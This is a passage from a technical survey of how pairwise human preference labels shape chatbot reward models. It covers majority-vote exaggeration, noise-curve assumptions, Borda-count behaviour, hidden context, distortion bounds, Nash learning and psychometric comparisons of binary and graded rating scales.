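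All these comparisons take average utility as the target. Shirali and colleagues give a reason for this besides fairness. Adding a constant to all of one group's utilities changes none of its choices but can change which group is worst off, so choice data cannot identify the answer that is best for the worst-off group. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities avoids this problem. The average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

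### Exaggeration from majority votes

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this deliberately, treating the minority votes as noise. Discarding those votes changes the voting rule that the rewards follow and also widens the reward gaps.

Suppose each rater independently prefers A with probability 0.6. The chance that at least three out of five pick A is

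10·0.6³·0.4² + 5·0.6⁴·0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

A reward model trained on majority labels from many pairs of this kind would see A-like answers win 68.3% of the time. It would learn a gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41. More lopsided preferences stretch even further:

| Individual preference for A | Majority of five for A | Gap from individual votes | Gap from majority votes | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
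| 75% | 89.6% | 1.10 | 2.16 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 2.20 | 4.75 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99.999% | 4.60 | 11.53 | 2.5 |

At a tilt strength of 5, the gap from individual votes in the first row multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by about 7.6, and the gap from majority votes multiplies them by about 46. If the untrained chatbot gives the two answers equally often, training raises A's share to 88% with individual votes and 98% with majority votes, although 40% of people prefer B in both cases.

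Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse the same effect in binary classification in general. Assuming normally distributed data, they show that a logistic model recovers the correct scale when fitted to all individual labels, but overstates it when fitted to majority labels, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. For close votes, the factor is about 1.9 with five raters and 4 with 25.

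Majority labels have one theoretical advantage when the model assumes the wrong noise curve. Extra raters then keep improving the estimated direction of the preferences, whereas they help little if the model uses every vote. Cheng and colleagues therefore see a case for majority voting when nobody can model the raters' uncertainty correctly. In their experiments, however, majority labels led to poorly calibrated probabilities and more classification errors.

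### The wrong noise curve

The utility gap inferred from a win rate also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. The table shows this gap for three shapes. The heavy-tailed one is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal curve but makes extreme values much more common. The three curves have the same height in the middle, so small gaps are nearly the same under all three.

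| Win rate | Logistic noise (Bradley-Terry) | Normal noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.05 | 2.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.71 | 6.68 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.93 | 15.02 |

Up to a win rate of 90%, the choice of curve hardly affects the estimated reward gap. At 99%, a Bradley-Terry fit exaggerates the gap by 24% if the noise is normal and compresses it by 31% if the noise is heavy-tailed. At 99.9%, the errors are 40% and 54%.

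Votes on a single pair can't show which curve is right, because each curve can produce any win rate. Chains of comparisons provide some evidence. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, logistic noise implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time, while normal noise implies 99.5%. Distinguishing the two would take around a thousand votes on A against C, even if the noise had the same spread in all three pairs.

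Whitfill and Slocum report that preference strengths, measured by how much people say they would pay for the better answer, have thinner tails than a logistic curve, and they count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But their measurements pool many different pairs, and the model's assumption is about the noise around the gap within each pair. The gaps themselves can have any distribution.

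The order can also depend on how consistently people choose, as in the tax-rule example. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two groups of raters and three answers. In it, DPO ranks the answer with the highest average utility too low when the sharpness is 1, but not when it is 1/2.

### Does only the order matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. This holds for picking the best of several drafts, and for policy training on a single prompt in the limit of very large κ, where the chatbot gives only the top answer.

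The argument fails for ordinary policy training, which maximises average reward. Suppose a network can learn either to give a decent answer every time, with a reward of 1, or to alternate between an excellent answer with a reward of 1.5 and a useless one with a reward of 0. The steady policy has the higher average, 1 against 0.75. Squaring the rewards keeps the three answers in the same order, but the averages become 1 and 1.125, so the alternating policy now has the higher average.

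Learning from binary labels also fails when improving one answer makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum describe a choice between two chatbots. One avoids a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, each worth 0.2. Counting wins favours the second chatbot by two to one. They prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always find the best available model.

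Such conflicts arise because a chatbot uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't learn the ideal answer to each one separately. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 examples held back from training in a DPO run, and 27% ended up with a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. Training made trade-offs between examples without any data on which ones mattered most.

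A Bradley-Terry fit infers preference strength from choice frequencies. Despite the theorem, it would get the trade-offs right if its assumption about noise held for every pair. The disagreement is therefore about whether that assumption is realistic, and the typo example is a good reason to doubt it.

Experiments also suggest that ranking answers correctly isn't enough for policy training. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often the rewards implied by DPO ranked pairs of answers correctly, and found that this accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of the trained model. Wrong reward sizes may be part of the reason, but the rewards could also be wrong about answers unlike those in the data.

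### Why rescaling doesn't help

If every gap were twice as large as it should be, a developer could halve κ and get exactly the right policy. Unequal stretching is harder to correct. In the majority-vote table, multiplying all rewards by 0.53 brings the 60% pair's gap back to 0.41 but leaves the 99% pair's gap at 6.1 instead of 4.6. At κ = 1, training would still multiply the 99% pair's odds by a factor about 4.5 times too large.

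A nonlinear correction can fix the distortion from majority voting. A developer who knows that five independent raters voted on each pair can calculate the individual win rate from each majority rate and use its log-odds. No such formula exists when raters' preferences differ. A fitted gap of 1.05 may come from a population in which everyone gains 1.05 units, or from one in which half gain 4 and half gain nothing, for an average of 2. A formula also can't distinguish the typo from the medical error, since both have the same fitted gap.

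Uneven attention can even reverse the order of the fitted rewards when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In an example modelled on one by Xing, answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily notice what is wrong with C when they see it next to B, but they compare A with the other two carelessly. With sharpness values of 0.2 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 0.1 for A against C, the first answer in each pair wins 55%, 73% and 55% of the time. A beats both B and C, but its average win rate is 55%, while B's is 59%, because B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and 73% of those with C. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A by 0.11.

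Such data don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Here the log-odds for A against C are 0.2, but those for A against B and B against C add up to 1.2. Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in human votes from Chatbot Arena and found more than chance would explain, so no single set of scores can reproduce those votes. Both uneven attention and disagreement between voters would produce this pattern, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible.

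## Voting theory: what pooled labels from disagreeing raters select

When no single set of scores can reproduce the votes, as Xing found for Chatbot Arena, a Bradley-Terry fit is a compromise between pairs. As noted earlier, it ranks answers by Borda count, the voting rule based on average win rates. Pooling labels from raters who want different things therefore works like an election, and we can learn a good deal from voting theory about which answer wins.

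### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Take a single prompt and suppose there are enough votes to make every win rate exact. Let P(y beats z) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z, and let D(z) be the frequency with which z appears in the comparisons. Suppose also that the reward model can give each answer any reward, whatever it gives the others. Halpern and colleagues differentiate the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to r(y) and get a slope proportional to

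Σ D(z)·[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)], summed over all answers z

The slope is zero at the minimum, so every answer satisfies

Borda(y) = Σ D(z)·P(y beats z) = Σ D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z))

The last expression is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it increases with r(y) because σ is an increasing function. An answer with a higher Borda count therefore always gets a higher reward. The fit reproduces each answer's average win rate exactly, even when it gets the win rates for individual pairs wrong.

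Ernst Zermelo published this identity in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Halpern and colleagues found the version closest to their own in a 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and colleagues. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF.

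A real reward model computes all its rewards with the same parameters, so it only approximates the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which is linear in fixed features can even rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. This can happen because the fit depends mostly on the features that matter in most comparisons, so the model can misrank a pair that differs in some other way. It cannot happen when each answer's reward can be set independently.

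### Winning every majority and still losing

One might hope that the learned order is right as long as the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues disprove this in Proposition 3.3 with three answers:

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Average win rate against the other two | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% | 2 |
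| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% | 1 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% | 0 |

The 10% who get little from B also get nothing from A. Every rater always picks the answer that is better for them, so A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But B beats C with 90%, which lifts its average vote share above A's. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted reward puts B ahead of A by about 0.15, although A is better by 3.2 units on average. Here disagreement alone produces the pattern seen in Xing's example of uneven attention.

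The Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, would put A first. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers who keep only the majority verdict on each pair replace the Borda count with this rule. The two methods fully match only when many raters judge each pair. With three raters per pair, B would still come first, winning 66.2% of the majority verdicts on average to A's 64.8%. With five raters, A would lead by 68.3% to 65.4%.

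### Context that the reward model cannot see

Majority labels help in that example because the majority favours the answer with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a case where the majority favours the answer with the lower average utility. A company builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its users which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from high-income families and prefer answers without it, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but it may leave low-income students unaware of how they could afford college.

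The Borda and Copeland rules both favour leaving the grant out. The rater's income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model as input. A rater's mood or the instructions they followed can also be hidden context. If raters could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average utility of each answer despite the hidden context, so the harm comes from combining disagreement with binary labels.

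Theorem 3.2 shows that binary labels are enough for the learned reward to rank any number of answers by average utility if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. This condition also prevents a wrong majority on a single pair. The only other requirement is a technical condition that rules out gaps in the noise. The ranking is correct because, when two answers are compared with the same third answer under equally distributed noise, the one with the higher average utility cannot win less often.

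Chatbot answers often violate the condition. Opinions about the grant answer vary much more than opinions about general advice on essays. A rater's opinions of different answers are also probably not independent, because a rater who likes brevity will tend to like all the short answers.

No algorithm that receives only anonymous votes can solve the problem in general. To prove this in Theorem 3.4, Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations, both of which get a utility of 0 from answer A. In the first, half the people get 3 from B and half get −1, so B is better by 1 on average. In the second, half get 1 and half get −3, so B is worse by 1 on average. Both populations split their votes evenly, so the algorithm must give the same output for both, and that output is wrong for at least one of them.

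In earlier results in choice theory, the impossibility came from not knowing the shape of the noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of people with unknown preferences is enough to cause it, even when the analyst knows exactly how each person's choices depend on utility, provided the relation is continuous, as it is in the Bradley-Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that if people always choose the answer that is better for them, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in their personal rankings. A person's top answer gets the same percentile whether they love it or barely prefer it to the rest, so strong feelings count for less than they do in average utility.

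### Compromises nobody loves

The Borda count can also favour an answer that is nobody's idea of excellent. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of raters who judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Utility for group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

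If everyone chooses with a sharpness of 1, groups 1 and 3 pick the medium summary over the short one with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and group 2 does so with probability σ(−3) = 0.047. The medium summary wins 50.3% of these comparisons and, by symmetry, 50.3% of those against the long one. The medium summary therefore gets the highest reward despite having the lowest average utility.

With sharpness 1, the fitted gap is only 0.013, so the three summaries are practically tied. But the gap grows as people choose more consistently. If they always picked what was better for them, the medium summary would win two thirds of its comparisons and the gap would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

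### How a third answer decides between two others

An answer's Borda count depends on its opponents, so the choice of opponents can change the result. Shirali and colleagues demonstrate this with two equally large groups:

| Answer | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a sharpness of 1, B beats A in 50.2% of comparisons, but A beats C in 57.5% and B beats C in only 52.0%. If A and B appear equally often in the data, B has the higher Borda count until C makes up about 3.7% of the sampled answers. Above that share, A has the higher count, even though no rater's preferences have changed. When all three answers appear equally often, the fitted reward is about 0.07 higher for A than for B, whereas average utility is 0.5 higher for B. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not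 correct this.

Developers may change these proportions without noticing. A chatbot often words the same answer in many ways, and every paraphrase of C adds another opponent that A beats more easily than B does. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives an answer less weight the more near-copies it has. The learned rewards then depend on how the developer chooses to measure similarity.

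Shirali and colleagues looked for such effects in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with neither leaning (7%). They inferred each group's utilities from how often its members chose each option, using a Bradley-Terry model extended to several options. C had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. D had the highest average utility. Shifting a fifth of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

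Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases, or 20%, and the top option in 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling was enough. These results are limited as evidence about chatbots, because a respondent who picks D is describing their own plans, not judging how good an answer is, and the researchers calculated the utilities and comparisons from a model.

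### Distortion: how much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible damage using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people may get half the average utility they could have had. The paper assumes that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness β. A person therefore picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 with probability σ(β).

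If each person contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part. For large β this is close to β/2.

An example with β = 4.6 shows where the loss comes from. One special answer has a utility of 1 for 19% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a utility of 0.1 for the 81% majority and 0 for the minority. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only 61% of the time because it hardly cares, so every pair ends in a tie. A method that receives only ties can pick the special answer only by luck, so it will usually deliver an average utility of 0.08. The special answer would give 0.19, which is 2.3 times as much. This ratio approaches the bound as the majority's utility shrinks towards zero.

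Gölz and colleagues also prove an upper bound for the Borda count, which is the square of the limit for all methods:

| β | Chance of picking the best answer over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The exact distortion of the Borda count is unknown, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. These figures are low for voting theory, which usually assumes that people never choose inconsistently. Under that assumption, Borda has infinite distortion, and the distortion of even the best randomised rules grows with the number of options. Inconsistent choices reduce distortion because they give some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

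### When training has to stay close to the starting chatbot

The bounds for Borda apply when training is free to choose any answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β once the usual penalty ties the chatbot to its starting behaviour. Their proof uses three answers, and the following numbers, with β = 4.6, fit its pattern:

| Answer | Utility for 96% of people | Utility for 4% of people | Average utility | Win rate against C |
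|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose 99% of the answers sampled for comparison are C. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C, and B does so slightly more often. A would beat B in 70% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to matter.

This would be harmless if the chatbot could learn to answer C, which has by far the highest reward. But suppose it almost never gives C at the start, and the constraint lets it choose only between A and B. Training then moves it towards B, although A is five times better on average. At β = 10, the same construction can make A about 640 times better than B.

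The damage depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and those the chatbot tends to give. Gölz and colleagues do not know how bad RLHF can be when both sets of answers come from the same source, which is probably closer to common practice. When developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

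The result also matters for public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with a Bradley-Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked ones more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked chatbot could be far less useful to the average user than another on the list.

### Why Nash learning reaches the lower bound

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rather than fitting a single reward function. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any other permitted policy. For a single prompt without a penalty, the solution is the one given by a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one answer beats every other by majority, the policy always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy chooses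 among those answers at random.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. Their argument starts from the shape of the logistic curve. For utilities between 0 and 1, the curve's tangent and chord give the bound

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β·[u(x)/4 − ℓ·u(y)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

Here u(x) and u(y) are average utilities. The bound is linear, so it also holds when x and y are policies that mix several answers. Now let N be the policy that Nash learning selects and O the permitted policy with the highest average utility. N wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted policy, because two players in a symmetric game can always force a tie by playing the same way. This includes its comparisons with O, so the left-hand side is at least zero when x is N and y is O. Therefore

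u(O)/u(N) ≤ 1/(4ℓ)

and writing out ℓ turns the right-hand side into the lower bound given above.

Borda's winner has no such guarantee against O. It is only certain to win at least half of its comparisons with a randomly sampled opponent. The proof for Borda therefore compares the winner with the average opponent, then the average opponent with O, which uses the inequality twice and squares the bound. Nash learning also keeps its guarantee when the policy has to stay close to the starting chatbot, because the same constraint applies to N and O. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would rely on the direct comparison and favour A.

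At β = 4.6 the guarantee is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call quite reasonable for a worst case. People could still end up with only 43% of the utility they could have had. Nash learning also doesn't always protect a minority with intense preferences. The medium-length summary beats both of the others by majority, so Nash learning would always choose it, as would Borda. Halpern and colleagues add that exact duplicates of an answer don't change maximal lotteries, but near-duplicates can.

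### Different answers for different groups

The Pell Grant problem would largely disappear if the assistant knew who was asking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to chatbots that know which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings. Training a separate policy for each group would work if the groups didn't overlap. But a user can be both a student and a parent, and covering every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, each with little data.

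The algorithm trains one policy that takes group membership into account, using one comparison per user. As data accumulate, it reaches the optimal distortion bound for every group at once. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but also grows as the smallest group becomes rarer. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the chatbot is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, using it brings no improvement over the general bound.

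Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure utility. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended chatbot answers, and the researchers simulated the choices, so the Bradley-Terry assumption held by construction. The method also needs a list of groups before training begins, so it cannot help a minority missing from that list.

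### What a little more information buys

Linking labels to raters can also help without personalised answers. Shirali and colleagues show that average utility becomes recoverable if one rater from each group judges every pair. Suppose there are k equally large groups, and group i has a utility gap of Δ_i between answers A and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each group's odds of picking A are e^(Δ_i), so

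P(all pick A)/P(all pick B) = e^(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k)

Dividing the log-odds among unanimous verdicts by k therefore gives exactly the average gap. In the earlier example, where half of the raters gained 4 units and the other half didn't care, pooled votes gave a gap of 1.05. Unanimous verdicts would give the correct average, 4/2 = 2.

However, the method ignores every pair on which the groups disagree, which is half of all pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three groups if a developer wants to train the chatbot directly on a loss of this kind and recover the average exactly. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the rewards would use all the data but take more computation. An option that needs less computation is to record which pairs of labels came from the same person, which is enough to estimate how much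 utility gaps vary between people and to correct DPO approximately.

Under stronger assumptions, even one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of known features and each person by the weights they give those features. It scales everyone's weights to the same overall size and assumes that a developer can ask about any trade-off between features. A person who cares little about one trade-off must then care more about another, and votes on other pairs reveal which. The developer can therefore work out the average weights, which determine that answer.

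One comparison per person still doesn't show how unequally people benefit. Two people with exactly opposite weights cancel out in every vote and in the average, so they can't be detected from the votes. Two comparisons per person would reveal the full distribution of weights, as would a single comparison in which people respond only if their preference is strong. The impossibility theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues doesn't apply here because the scaling rules out populations in which some people have larger utilities than others.

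*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) starts from full rankings and treats voters and options as points in space, where a larger distance means a worse option for that voter. With rankings alone, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of 3. The paper also lets voters mark a preference as strong when the preferred option is, say, less than half as far away as the next one. With two options, these marks lower the theoretical minimum from 3 to 2, but with ten options they lower it only to 2.88. The paper's own rule does much better than 3 when voters have a strong preference near the top of their rankings. These improvements require voters to mark every strong preference. If marking is voluntary, the worst case stays at 3, since voters may mark nothing.

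Numerical reports can reduce distortion further. Abbaszadeh and colleagues cite results by Amanatidis and others for deterministic rules that also use full rankings of m options. Without any numbers, distortion grows like m². One utility report per person reduces this to m, about log m reports reduce it to √m, and about (log m)² reports keep it below a constant. These figures are not comparable with the β bounds, which assume random choices and no rankings, but in both settings the first few reports of preference strength reduce distortion a lot.

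### Misreporting

We have assumed so far that raters are honest, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives them a reason to lie, as voting theorists have long known. Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, A, C. If everyone votes honestly, A's average win rate is 77.5% and B's is 72.5%. If B's 45 supporters pretend to prefer C to A, A's average falls to 55%, so B wins with its unchanged 72.5%. This particular lie fails under the Copeland rule, because A still beats both B and C by 55 to 45.

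A paid annotator who sees a few random pairs has little opportunity for such tactics, but an organised group on a public voting site has more, because it can see which chatbots are close rivals. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer would make lying easier still, because anyone who wants more influence can mark every preference as strong without knowing anything about the other voters.

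### Should average utility be the target?

In much of this theory, the goal is to maximise average utility. The Pell Grant example is a good argument for this goal, since a majority should not be able to save itself a few seconds of reading by depriving someone else of an education. But maximising average utility can also let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes an election in which all voters but one prefer the first candidate, but the remaining voter's utility from the second is large enough to outweigh everyone else's. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

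Majority and Borda rules prevent this because a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Borda also favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that delight some and anger others. Halpern and colleagues note that this can look like consensus, but that critics see a bias towards blandness. Average utility rates an answer worth 2 to everyone the same as an answer worth 3 to half and 1 to the other half, although many people would prefer the equal one. Shirali and colleagues, who argue for average utility, accept that the choice is social and political and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

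Limiting each person's utilities to the range from 0 to 1, as Gölz and colleagues do, is a reasonable compromise. A large minority with a lot at stake can then prevail over an almost indifferent majority, but one person cannot outweigh thousands who care even slightly. The limit also hides differences in how much people have at stake. If one person's worst possible answer deprives her of a college education and another's wastes a minute, both losses count as 1.

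In standard reward learning, whether A or B wins depends on how often C happened to appear in the training data. Supporters of average utility, consensus and majority rule disagree about which should win, but none of their arguments supports making the result depend on C's frequency.

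## Psychometric studies of two-point and graded scales

Numerical reports of preference strength reduce distortion only if people can put accurate numbers on their feelings. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how well people do this. They compare two-point scales, such as yes or no, with graded scales, which offer several ordered options, such as one to five stars. Most studies use questionnaires about personality, shops or careers, so the figures are only a rough guide to judgments of chatbot answers.

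### What a cut-off discards

Suppose people like an answer to different degrees, and a form records only whether each person's liking exceeds a cut-off. Two people far apart on the same side of the cut-off get the same label, while two nearly identical people on opposite sides get different ones. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give a formula for the loss when the original ratings follow a normal curve. If a share p of the ratings lies above the cut-off and q = 1 − p below it, the correlation between ratings and labels is

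h/√(pq)

where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. With ratings measured in standard deviations, h is the covariance between ratings and labels, and √(pq) is the standard deviation of the labels.

| Split | Correlation with the original ratings | Share of variance kept | Labels needed to replace 100 graded ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.80 | 64% | 157 |
| 75:25 | 0.73 | 54% | 186 |
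| 90:10 | 0.585 | 34% | 292 |
| 99:1 | 0.27 | 7% | about 1,400 |

The last column applies to detecting a weak correlation between the ratings and something else, such as the length of the answer. It follows the psychologist Jacob Cohen's 1983 suggestion to express the loss as a number of discarded observations. In an example by MacCallum and colleagues, a study of 50 people has an 84% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. After an even split, the chance falls to 63%, the same as with 32 people and the full ratings, so the split is equivalent to discarding 36% of the sample.

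Whether yes-or-no answers are less efficient than grades depends on how long each takes. If a yes-or-no answer takes half as long as a grade, it gives more information per hour at an even split but less at 90:10. Very rare signals are even less informative. If liking were normally distributed among Meta AI users and they pressed the heart whenever their liking passed a fixed threshold, the 0.1% rate would imply a correlation of only 0.11 between hearts and liking.

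Agreement between raters also looks worse after a split. Cohen assumed that splitting two variables at their means multiplies their correlation by 0.80 twice. MacCallum and colleagues correct this to

r after both splits = 2·arcsin(r)/π

Two raters whose graded judgments correlate at 0.90 would therefore have yes-or-no judgments that correlate at 0.71, whereas Cohen's rule gives 0.57. Low agreement on binary labels may come partly from the format.

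Splitting graded measures in two can also produce spurious effects. MacCallum and colleagues built a dataset of 100 cases in which two predictors correlated at 0.50, but only the first had any influence of its own on the outcome. A regression on the unsplit data gave the second predictor a weight of zero. After they split both predictors at the median, the second had a statistically significant effect. Suppose the outcome is an answer's usefulness, and the predictors are its accuracy and length. Once accuracy is recorded only as "high" or "low", length still helps predict which of the "high" answers are the most accurate, so part of accuracy's effect shows up as an effect of length. This error comes from splitting the predictors, and a thumbs signal splits only the outcome. But a developer who predicted usefulness from yes-or-no ratings of accuracy could end up rewarding length.

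In *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, Streiner (2002) accepts splitting a highly skewed variable into two categories, whereas MacCallum and colleagues would keep the full ratings and transform them. For reward learning, skew is a reason not to split, because a split makes a few very strong feelings indistinguishable from mild ones.

### Telling good from bad, and saying yes

More labels can make up for lost precision, but not for differences in how strict raters are. Every yes-or-no answer depends on both how well a person can tell good from bad and how good something must seem before that person says yes. Signal detection theory separates these two factors.

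Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, use it for people who judge whether sentences sound acceptable. In their example, a person approves 20 of 25 acceptable sentences and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones. The hit rate H is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.4. Let z(H) be the point on the standard normal curve with a share H of the area below it. Then

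sensitivity = z(H) − z(F) = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = −0.294

The negative criterion means that this person leans towards yes. A stricter person with the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0.5 would approve 52% of the acceptable sentences and 15% of the unacceptable ones. Overall, the first person approves 60% of the sentences and the stricter person 33%. If each person had judged a different chatbot, and the two chatbots were equally good, the chatbots' log-odds scores would differ by 1.10 entirely because one judge was stricter. A three-to-one vote produces a gap of the same size.

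Asking people to choose between two answers largely removes this problem. If a person approves whatever feels better than some threshold t, the thumbs signals for A and B depend on u(A) − t and u(B) − t, plus noise. The choice between them depends on the difference, so t cancels out. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, point out that choices can instead have a position bias, such as a tendency to pick the left-hand option. Shuffling the positions balances that bias but can't correct for a threshold. Studies that use choices also need slightly fewer participants to detect a difference of a given size.

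Düvel and Kopiez still prefer single judgments for some questions. They tested whether 177 listeners could tell a real guitar amplifier from a digital imitation. They played one recording at a time because people don't normally hear both versions of a song. Chatbot users also usually see only one reply.

### When the threshold picks the winner

Suppose everyone rates answer A 7 out of 10, while 60% of people rate answer B 10 and the other 40% rate it 1. If the ratings measure utility, A is better on average, by 7 to 6.4. With an approval threshold of 6, A ranks first because everyone gives it a thumbs-up and only 60% give B one. With a threshold of 8, B ranks first because it keeps its 60% and nobody approves of A. In a pairwise vote, B wins 60 to 40 whatever the threshold. In this example, thumbs ratings put the better answer first only if raters are lenient, while pairwise comparisons put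 it second.

Raters with different thresholds can do better than raters who all share one. If thresholds are spread evenly between 1 and 10 and have nothing to do with people's tastes, an answer that someone rates x gets that person's approval with probability (x − 1)/9. The overall approval rate is then

(average rating − 1)/9

which is 67% for A and 60% for B. Approval rates now rank any set of answers by their average rating, even though each person gives only a yes or a no. Real thresholds are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A developer could create the spread by asking each rater whether an answer deserves at least a certain grade, and choosing the grade at random. This would only work if raters used the grades in the same way.

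### Estimating how strict each rater is

Item response models can estimate thresholds from the labels. They come from educational testing, where the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The simplest version for thumbs signals is

P(rater i approves answer j) = σ(q_j − t_i)

where q_j is the quality of the answer and t_i is the rater's threshold. Suppose two raters judge the same set of answers. Among the answers that exactly one of them approves, the odds that it is rater 1 are e^(t₂ − t₁), however good the answers are. If rater 1 is the only one to approve in 30 cases and rater 2 in 10, rater 2's threshold is higher by about ln 3, or 1.10.

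By the same calculation, among raters who approve exactly one of answers A and B, the odds that they approve A are e^(q_A − q_B), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The rater's threshold cancels out, so one person's thumbs ratings of A and B can replace a pairwise comparison.

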